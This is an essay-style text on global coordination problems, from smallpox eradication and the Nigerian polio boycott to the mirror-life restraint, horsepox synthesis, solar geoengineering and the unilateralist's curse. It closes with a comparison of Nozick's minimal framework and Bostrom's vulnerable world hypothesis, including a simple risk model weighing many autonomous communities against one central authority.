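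### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. Any country where it circulated could reinfect the others, and each government decided for itself how hard to fight it. The World Health Assembly, through which governments direct the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved in 1959 to eradicate the disease, but progress was slow. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that in 1967 health workers began to search for new cases, isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone who had been near them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

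Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* points out that smallpox would still exist if health workers had failed to contain the last case. Rich countries had good reason to help, because eradication meant they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous.

Barrett (2007) reports in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs. The campaign struggled to raise money, even though in theory no country should have been tempted to free-ride and those that could afford it should have been willing to help those that could not. Barrett concludes that the campaign's success was not inevitable.

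Countries also had different priorities. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where smallpox circulated in a mild form and famine was a much bigger problem. An Ethiopian government that cared only about its own people could reasonably have spent its money on food rather than vaccination. But if outsiders paid for vaccination, Ethiopia had little reason to object, so aid could solve the problem without penalties.

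Smallpox was an unusually easy disease to eradicate. It infected only humans, health workers could recognise it at a glance, and a single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Polio is harder to eradicate because most infected people have no symptoms and children need several doses of the vaccine.

### The polio vaccine boycott

Between July 2003 and August 2004, five states in northern Nigeria suspended oral polio vaccination. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) traces the decision to a few influential people. Datti Ahmed, a physician who led the country's Supreme Council for Sharia, claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained substances that reduce fertility. Ibrahim Shekarau, the new governor of Kano state, had won election with the council's support, and he halted vaccination there. Four states resumed within a few months, but Kano did not resume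 for about a year.

Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation* (2006), a report by the US public health agency CDC, found that polio had entered 21 previously polio-free countries between 2002 and 2005. Genetic sequencing linked the outbreaks in 18 of them to Nigeria. The virus passed through Chad to Sudan, and from there to Saudi Arabia and Yemen, before reaching Indonesia and Somalia. Yemen had 478 cases, Indonesia 299, Somalia 154 and Sudan 146. Ghinai and colleagues report that responding to the outbreaks cost the eradication programme more than $500 million.

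The boycott made an existing problem much worse. CDC dates the first of these importations to September 2002, ten months before the boycott began. Northern Nigeria was already a weak link, since only 4% of children there received a full course of routine vaccines in 2003.

The virus failed to establish itself in eight of the countries it entered, but it caused outbreaks lasting more than six months in the other 13. The median vaccination rate was 83% in the first group and 52% in the second. Eradication follows the minimum rule, but how much one country's failure harms the others also depends on their own defences. Vaccination worked like the private dikes on Anarchia, giving many of Nigeria's neighbours partial protection.

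#### A mistake mixed with a conflict

The boycott is a spoiler case, because eradication required everyone's cooperation and a few state governments could block it. It was partly an honest mistake. Shekarau said that losing up to ten children to polio was a lesser evil than making hundreds of thousands of girls infertile, which would have been sound reasoning if the vaccine had really caused infertility. People in Kano also had reason to be suspicious, because several children had died there in 1996 during a drug trial that Pfizer allegedly ran without proper consent.

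The parties also had different interests. Ghinai and colleagues cite the view that Shekarau gained politically from making trouble for Nigeria's president, and a WHO official told them that his state was using vaccination to extract money from the federal government. Many residents could not see why outsiders offered free polio drops while other diseases killed more of their children.

The federal government's test results did not persuade the boycott's leaders, because they did not trust the government or its foreign partners. Federal, religious and state authorities eventually sent their own teams to test the vaccine in South Africa, India and Indonesia. One team leader, Haruna Kaita, reported traces of oestrogen, which the eradication programme said were far too small to affect health. Kano finally agreed to use vaccine bought from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country, and Shekarau had his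 daughter vaccinated in public.

Pressure also helped end the boycott. Kaufmann and Feldbaum (2009), in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*, credit both scientific evidence and persuasion by political allies and religious authorities. Saudi Arabia considered requiring vaccination for pilgrims from Kano. This would have penalized the boycott by restricting access to the pilgrimage, a separate part of the relationship, as Barrett recommends in his analysis of enforcement.

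The WHO's rules at first allowed it to deal only with national governments, but a state government was making the decision. The WHO's representative, David Heymann, made progress by breaking with convention and contacting Shekarau directly. An international body that oversees many autonomous communities would also need to know which of them makes the decision.

The effects lasted well beyond the boycott. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* reports that young children in Nigeria needed eight or more doses because so much virus was circulating there, while three or four are enough in most of the world. According to *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus type 1*, Africa did not become free of wild polio until 20 years after the original global target.

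### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Unlike eradication, which requires everybody to act, avoiding some dangers requires everybody to hold back. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Any laboratory that knew the technique could have gone ahead on its own judgement.

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss their safety together. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of people escaping the unilateralist's curse by creating a new procedure for group decisions. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

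Conditions favoured the moratorium because few laboratories had the technique, their scientists knew one another, and many depended on the same public funders. The scientists also gave up only about seven months of research. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists can hold back briefly while they settle on rules, but it is much weaker evidence that they could give up a valuable technology for good.

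It is hard to say whether the pause prevented any harm. The research later proved much safer than its critics had feared, and bacteria with added human genes now make insulin. The scientists may have delayed something harmless, but they did not know that in 1974, and a short delay was worth accepting to find out.

### The call not to build mirror life

Scientists are now trying to arrange a much longer period of restraint, this time on creating mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might fail to stop mirror ones.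 Infections could then spread among people, animals and plants, with few treatments available.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned of these risks in *Science*. They said nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Some of the signatories had once worked towards creating mirror life. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says that they, like most scientists who had considered the question, had expected mirror organisms to be harmless because they would interact little with ordinary life. Public funders evidently saw no great danger either. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported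 related work.

This case resembles the unilateralist's curse because several well-meaning groups were pursuing something they had judged too favourably. They changed course after sharing their evidence and reasoning, which is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest. Changing course was easier because they had little to lose. The WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it.

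#### Where the restraint stands in 2026

Nobody has yet created mirror life. In July 2026, Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no research group was known to be trying. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) says that scientists might be able to develop it in the next 10 to 30 years.

The restraint was still mostly voluntary. Several American funders had refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But in February Ireland found that no general moratorium was in force, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association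 later issued a joint statement that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The British government also promised to work on the risks, including through international discussions. These steps are encouraging, but they do not bind laboratories that disagree.

People also disagree about which research to permit. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins, would be a major step towards a mirror organism, but it could also make useful mirror molecules easier to produce. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. Others fear that broad restrictions would stifle useful medicine. The closer the permitted research comes to a complete organism, the less work remains for a laboratory that later decides to make one.

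The evidence is incomplete too. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would evade the immune system. Fady proposes experiments that could test this without bringing anyone closer to making mirror life. If the danger proved smaller than the scientists feared, they could relax their position, as their predecessors did after 1975.

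This restraint is harder to keep than the DNA moratorium because it has to last much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable laboratory has a 1% chance per year of going ahead. A hundred laboratories would have a 56% chance of all keeping to a seven-month pause. Ten laboratories would have only a 5% chance of all keeping to a thirty-year pause, because over 300 laboratory-years there are many more chances for one of them to change course. In March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more actors might try. An agreement is probably easiest to reach now, while nobody can yet break it.

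### Publishing nuclear secrets

Restraint is especially fragile when the dangerous act is revealing information. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that when a uranium atom splits, it releases more neutrons than it takes to split it. He realised this could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same.

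When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that disclosure was now in the public interest. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Rotblat's change of mind suggests an error of judgement rather than a conflict of interests. It is less clear that his silence would have prevented anything, since other physicists could make the same discovery and decide for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues offer the case only as a possible example of the curse, and think it may be too soon to say whether the disclosure did more harm than good.

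Forty years later, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and decided to publish it. The few governments that knew had all kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon, but thought the benefits would be greater.

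In 1979 the American government obtained a court order that stopped a magazine from publishing an article. It could not stop every other publisher, and it dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine then published its article.

The case fits the curse in one respect, because a single actor with sincere motives did what all the others had declined to do. But the governments' silence was poor evidence that secrecy served the common good, since each had a selfish reason to keep a powerful weapon from its rivals and would have stayed silent even if disclosure had been best for the world. The secret was also less well protected than the governments had supposed, because a magazine could piece it together. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, and its effect on public scrutiny is just as hard to measure.

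### The horsepox synthesis

A laboratory can also threaten what a joint effort has already achieved. After smallpox disappeared from nature, the WHO's member states resolved in 1996 to destroy the last stocks of the virus in 1999. They let the date pass, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples. Destroying the samples would no longer be enough to prevent smallpox from returning if somebody could make the virus from scratch.

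In 2017 the public learned that a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta had created horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to be dangerous to people. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company, had supported the work, hoping to produce a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to settle an argument about whether a virus of this family could be recreated. He thought governments needed to accept that it could and prepare for it.

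Critics of the experiment and its publication argued that safer vaccines already existed, and that a successful demonstration would make it easier for someone else to recreate smallpox. Defenders replied that specialists already knew it could be done. This reply supports warning governments, which Evans could have done privately, more than it supports publishing the details.

Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's internal committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. One approval was enough, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. If three journals each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 41%. This figure is only illustrative, because journals also reject papers for reasons unrelated to safety.

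A group of scientific journals had tried to guard against this problem in 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such procedures, though not legally binding, may have reduced the curse. But as the horsepox paper shows, when each journal screens separately, another journal can still publish a paper that one has refused.

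The case probably combines the curse with a conflict of interests. Evans and his critics all wanted to prevent smallpox from returning, and disagreed about whether the work would help. But a company that hopes to sell a vaccine has a financial reason to judge the project favourably, while everybody bears the risk. Nobody is known to have used the work to cause harm, which is reassuring but does not settle whether the decision was sensible, because the critics feared an unlikely event with enormous consequences.

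### Private companies and solar geoengineering

The company Make Sunsets has tested how governments respond to a lone actor that cannot yet do much damage. In 2022 its founder released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without seeking the government's permission. The quantities were far too small to measurably affect the world's temperature. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to fund such releases.

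Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and the company then launched balloons from Nevada. This is a small example of activity moving to a place that permits it. In the earlier comparison of a hundred governments, such movement greatly increased the total risk.

American authorities have also responded. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 passed laws against releasing substances to alter the weather or the sunlight reaching the ground. In April 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets about its activities. A state's ban can stop launches within its borders, but a large release elsewhere could still affect its residents.

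Another company, Stardust, has more ambitious plans. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a system for reflecting sunlight with particles of its own design, and says it would deploy them only on behalf of governments. If it keeps to that, the company would expand what governments can do but would not decide independently to deploy the particles. It could still increase the danger by selling the system to a state that could not have developed one alone.

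These companies may believe that cooling the planet would do good, but they also stand to profit from it. Their activities show how the free-driver problem could arise, but so far they have not been an example of its harm. Governments could react because the first releases were tiny and the company advertised them. They would have had much less time if they had first learned of the matter from a full-scale release.

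### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

None of these lone acts is known to have caused a global catastrophe, and people now admire many others who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* names Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The essay argues that the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs in most areas. It also argues that in areas that need special caution, such as weapons, the dangers are already well known and altruists acting alone play at most a minor part.

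Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is not at all clear that following their principle of conformity would have made things better in the past, because mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress. In their 2013 working paper, they even noted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun.

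Several of these examples have little to do with the curse. Slaveholders rejected Tubman's aims, not just her methods, and the Nazis rejected Schindler's, so their opposition was no evidence that Tubman or Schindler had made a mistake. Semmelweis is a better example, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing in one hospital, count the deaths and stop if it did harm, which is not possible with an aerosol release or an escaped pathogen.

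Petrov's case supports caution, since his doubts helped stop others from considering a launch. When a mistaken approval could start a nuclear war, it makes sense to let many people veto a launch. The principle of conformity would ordinarily make people slower to block an action, but Petrov was right to object because the stakes were so unequal.

#### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American military position was. Many other people had access to the papers, and most presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, it seems he would have had to keep silent.

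One reply is that the vote could include more people. The leak affected the whole American public, many of whom might have voted for it. This defends Ellsberg's decision, but it also makes the principle easier to evade. Someone who wants to act alone can usually imagine that a wider public would approve, particularly if secrecy prevents anyone from asking them.

A commenter on the critical essay gives a perhaps better answer. Many of the officials who stayed silent had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed, so they had their own reasons for secrecy. Their silence was then only weak evidence that a leak would be harmful, just as the nuclear governments' silence was only weak evidence against publishing their secret. A whistleblower often has strong reasons to doubt that the others are trying to serve the common good.

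#### Why the past may be a poor guide

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done good overall, because such action may have offset scholars' excessive deference in earlier centuries. That deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, and scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so the curse could do more harm today. The essay's counterargument is that pressure to conform will always be part of the human condition.

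Each could be right about a different field. An academic may be too timid to criticise a senior colleague and too eager to publish a striking experiment first. The horsepox team faced strong criticism, but it had a company's support and a result nobody else had achieved.

Commenters on the essay disagree about whether new technology has made unilateral action more dangerous. One says that such action may do good until suddenly it does not, because new inventions can affect the whole species. Another replies that people could have said the same in every age, from bronze to gunpowder, and that humanity has come through well. The first answers that if one person had not invented the machine gun, someone else soon would have, whereas some future inventions could do permanent damage. That possibility is a good reason not to treat a thousand years of useful inventions as evidence that mirror life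 would be safe.

The essay is also too quick to dismiss altruists as a source of danger. Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* believed they were serving the public when they disclosed information about nuclear weapons, and scientists pursuing mirror cells expected the cells to be harmless. But mirror life does support the essay's advice to argue from specific harms. Scientists abandoned it because a detailed assessment persuaded them, and a bare appeal to conformity would probably have achieved much less.

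### What the historical record leaves out

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that unilateral action may only appear to have done good, because its successes, though less frequent than its failures, were more extreme. People remember Galileo but not the many cranks who were equally sure everyone else was wrong. But rare successes can outweigh common failures. If 90 lone acts each do 1 unit of harm and 10 each do 50 units of good, most are mistakes, yet together they do a net 410 units of good.

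In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly expecting that a few could do little harm. Many others could have imported wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a clearer case of harm than the nuclear disclosures. Its main features are the ones that matter for catastrophes: one person could act, the effects spread, and nobody could undo them.

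#### Restraint that nobody notices

Decisions not to act are harder to trace than actions because they often leave no evidence. People know of Rotblat's vow of silence only because he later broke it and explained why. Another physicist who made the same discovery and told nobody would not appear in the record. Someone who abandons a dangerous idea may be unable to explain the decision without spreading the idea.

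This makes wise restraint look rarer than it was, but it also hides unwise restraint. A researcher who was too timid to pursue a valuable drug leaves no trace, and neither do the patients it would have saved. Nobody can tell from the record alone which omission is larger, so a fuller history would not necessarily favour caution.

Successful restraint can also look unnecessary afterwards. If nobody ever builds a mirror organism, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary. Researchers could check the fears about recombinant DNA because the research resumed, but without a mirror organism they will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

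#### Disasters too rare or too large to observe

A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each lone act has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. On average, each act does about 9 units of net harm. Yet there is a 37% chance that the first hundred acts will include no disaster, and acting alone will then seem to have always succeeded. A hundred acts without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 3% per act.

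The problem is worse if the disaster would leave nobody to record it. If people in each of a thousand worlds carried out a hundred such acts, and every act had a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 366 of the worlds would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find that no lone act had ever destroyed humanity, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

Lesser disasters are more informative because people survive to count them. If each act also had a 10% chance of causing a serious but survivable disaster, historians in the surviving worlds would find about ten such disasters among their hundred acts. A record with none would then be strong evidence that the chance was lower than 10%. It would be weaker evidence about a hazard like vacuum decay, which causes no smaller disasters that could serve as a warning.

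## Whether pluralism and security are opposed

History cannot rule out a hazard that would leave no historians, so the debate about living among many independent communities rests largely on argument. The case that such a world cannot be safe runs as follows:

1. Some technology will let a single community, or someone living in it, devastate all the others.
2. If many communities each decide what to do with that technology, one of them will eventually cause the disaster.
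3. The others can neither shield themselves nor rely on promises of restraint.
4. A world of many autonomous communities therefore needs common control strong enough to stop any of them.
5. Control that strong would leave the communities little autonomy.

Anyone who accepts every step of the argument has to choose between pluralism and security. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published three years after he helped to describe the unilateralist's curse, makes the best-known case for strong control. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes the best-known case for a world of communities under a very weak centre. Each leaves more room for the other's concerns than one might expect.

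### What the framework for utopia leaves to the centre

Nozick argues that only a minimal state is justified, one that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. This state is also his framework for utopia, and communities inside it may adopt rules that the state itself may not impose. One community may restrict what its members read, and another may share all income equally and require anyone who opts out to leave.

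Part of the case for the framework is that nobody knows enough to do better. In a passage that Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes, Nozick calls it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design the ideal pattern for society by plan, even if there were only one. It is better to let communities experiment and let people's choices about where to live eliminate the failures. Nozick also compares diverse communities to genetic variety in a species, which helps when conditions change greatly. People can return to a pattern they once rejected more easily than evolution can recover a lost mutation.

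The central authority has more duties than one might expect of a "minimal" one. It stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. That right raises hard cases, such as a member who wants to leave after the community has paid for years of their training, or one who has committed an offence and not yet served the punishment. Children are an even harder case, because Nozick thinks they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, although their own community may want to keep them from finding out. Someone would also have to control an authority powerful enough to do all this, but Nozick says he has nothing special to add on that question to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

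#### Risky acts

A community that lets a pathogen escape has not invaded anyone, but Nozick does not conclude that other communities must tolerate it. He regards risk as a serious problem for any theory of natural rights. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to say how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it violates no rights. One option is to forbid any act whose expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity) exceeds a fixed limit. Nozick finds no principled way to set that limit. But almost any limit would forbid risking everyone's survival, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths.

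Society could prohibit a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Compensating victims afterwards may work for car crashes, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive the money. Nozick accepts that people may forbid dangerous acts in advance, but holds that those who gain security must compensate people for any serious disadvantage the ban causes. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, they owe that person something like the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who must give up an unusually dangerous process but has other ways to earn a living.

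Nozick also noticed that small risks add up. Banning every slightly risky act would be needlessly strict, because some could safely be allowed. But choosing which ones to allow seems to require a central body, and Nozick admits that nobody has described a spontaneous process that would make this choice. A hundred laboratories that each run a small risk present this problem. A minimal state could therefore ban a few catastrophic activities and even limit how many laboratories may do something moderately dangerous.

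According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only respect for a set of negative rights, which are rights against interference. A right not to be killed by a neighbour's experiment is a natural candidate. But Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of even a minimal state fails at every step. If Warren is right, a minimal framework needs another justification, though people with very different philosophies could accept it simply because they want to survive.

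### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

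- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

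Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Harsh penalties would not be enough to prevent this. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Other vulnerabilities have different causes and need different remedies.

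| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Nuclear bombs from household materials | Preventive policing inside every state |
| Powerful actors gain by causing destruction | A nuclear first strike that disarms the rival | Global governance |
| Many actors each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
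| Everyone wrongly believes that something is safe | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |

Preventive policing could extend to constant surveillance of everyone. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs of danger and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output.

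Pluralism and security conflict most when a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to go without the necessary safeguards. A state that refused them out of respect for privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. On this view, a community could endanger everyone just by keeping a constitution that forbids searches.

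Bostrom offers no judgement on whether, on balance, the world should build such a system, and his argument supports only certain kinds of power. Governments would need the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to solve coordination problems that would otherwise devastate civilisation. They would not need power over religion, property or schooling, so in principle the argument does not justify interfering in most of a community's life.

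### How much of the argument survives

#### Whether such a technology exists

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's view with an opposite one, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technologies which make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Many positions lie between the two, and no experiment can decide among them, because the question concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent.

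A safe past is poor evidence for a friendly world, because new knowledge can reveal dangers that centuries of experience gave no hint of. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain covered by a thin inert layer. Fire would be unknown there. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a blaze that fed on the atmosphere and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

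Nielsen adds that how destructive something is depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage where builders use fire-resistant materials and the city has a fire brigade, and a pathogen's effect depends on people's immune systems. Communities can therefore influence whether a technology threatens them all. Their variety may also help, because some communities may not be exposed to a given harm. A virus that spreads through crowded cities and air travel might miss a community that has little of either. Such differences offer much less protection against a change in the global climate.

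#### Whether somebody would use it

Even a tiny risk per community adds up across enough communities and enough time, but that risk depends partly on what people want. Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against weapons that individuals can make. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would require. If one is enough, it makes little difference whether there are 4,000 or 8,000.

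He is more hopeful when only states have the power. A technology that rewards striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. We can therefore be much more confident that somebody will use a dangerous technology when billions of individuals could than when ten communities could. Good relations among ten communities might partly substitute for control.

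#### Whether weaker measures would be enough

Several proposed measures are much less drastic than a world police force. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff at some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs the machines. Researchers could also try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because it is partly a public good, and wonders whether a tax on dangerous technology could correct this. Such measures work as long as the danger requires rare equipment or skills, but Bostrom regards them as partial protection because they fail if people already have the ingredients at home.

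A voluntary agreement is less dependable. Nozick predicts that landowners who all adopted the same rule for their separate plots could not keep it up, because "unanimity is only as strong as its weakest link" and outsiders would tempt somebody to defect. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by disarming, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom infers that the world should not count on improvising cooperation once a worse danger appears.

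The nuclear record also suggests that containing a dangerous technology does not always require a world government. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and credits this partly to treaties and other efforts against their spread. It also helped that bomb material is very hard to make. The argument that pluralism and security are opposed is therefore strong for technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and impossible to defend against, and much weaker for those that require a large factory or a fleet of aircraft.

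### Comparing many communities with one authority

Suppose that a central authority prevents every catastrophe that the communities would otherwise cause, but may bring about a disaster of its own through error or tyranny. Let *p* be the chance that one community causes a catastrophe in a century, *N* the number of communities able to, and *c* the chance of a disaster caused by the authority. If the communities' risks are independent and both kinds of disaster are equally bad, the authority makes the world safer when

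*c* < 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With 100 communities and a *p* of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 9.5%, so an authority with a 5% chance of disaster is an improvement. With ten communities, the right-hand side is only 1%, and the same authority is five times as dangerous as the independence it replaces. If *c* is 5%, central control is worthwhile only if each community's risk is above about 0.05% when there are 100 communities, or 0.5% when there are ten.

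Real authorities also miss things. If a fraction *f* of each community's risk remains, the total risk under an authority is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *fp*)ᴺ.

The figures in the table are invented. They are for 100 communities with a *p* of 0.1%, and are based on the assumption that an authority with a narrow job is less likely than a world government to become a tyranny.

| Arrangement | Authority's own chance of disaster | Share of communities' risk that remains | Total risk in a century |
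|---|---|---|---|
| No common authority | 0% | All | 9.5% |
| Strong world government | 5% | None | 5.0% |
| Effective ban on a few activities | 1% | One fifth | 3.0% |
| The same ban, widely evaded | 1% | Four fifths | 8.6% |

The narrow ban does best when it works, but it does worse than the world government if its own chance of disaster is above about 3%, or if more than about two fifths of the communities' risk remains. The choice therefore depends on whether inspectors can find violations without acquiring the powers of a world government.

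#### When the disasters are not equally bad

People may recover from tyranny but not from extinction. If the authority's disaster destroys only a share *h* of what is valuable about the future, the relevant comparison is between *c* × *h* and the communities' risk. A 15% chance of a tyranny that destroys half the value counts as a 7.5% chance of extinction, which is less than the communities' 9.5%.

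*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case of this kind. In it, a strong world government would reduce the chance that terrorists kill everyone this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5% less valuable at all times. That loss is certain, so *c* is 1 and *h* is 5%. The world keeps 99% of its expected value without the government and 95% with it, so creating the government would do more harm than good. It would do more good than harm if the terrorist risk were above 5%.

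The essay offers this as a counterexample to the idea that reducing existential risk should always come first, so it stipulates the numbers rather than estimating them. A defender of control could object that the threat may not end with the century. If the 1% risk recurred for six centuries, the chance of surviving all six would be 94%, and the government would be the better choice. A critic could reply that it is unrealistic to assume the government would never make a catastrophic mistake of its own.

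Permanence matters on both sides. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that artificial general intelligence could make a political system last indefinitely. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. A dictator who at first held power for only ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to keep power permanently. *h* would then be much larger than for any tyranny in history.

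The comparison depends on several unknowns: how many communities could cause a catastrophe, how likely each is to do so, how independent their risks are, and how likely and how lasting a central tyranny would be. The authority's own risk may be the hardest to estimate because there has never been a world government to study, whereas careful study could reduce the uncertainty about a particular pathogen.

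### Mistakes with no rival to correct them

Bostrom himself states the case against central control well. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress could end, since the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He adds that ubiquitous surveillance could help despots resist rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone.

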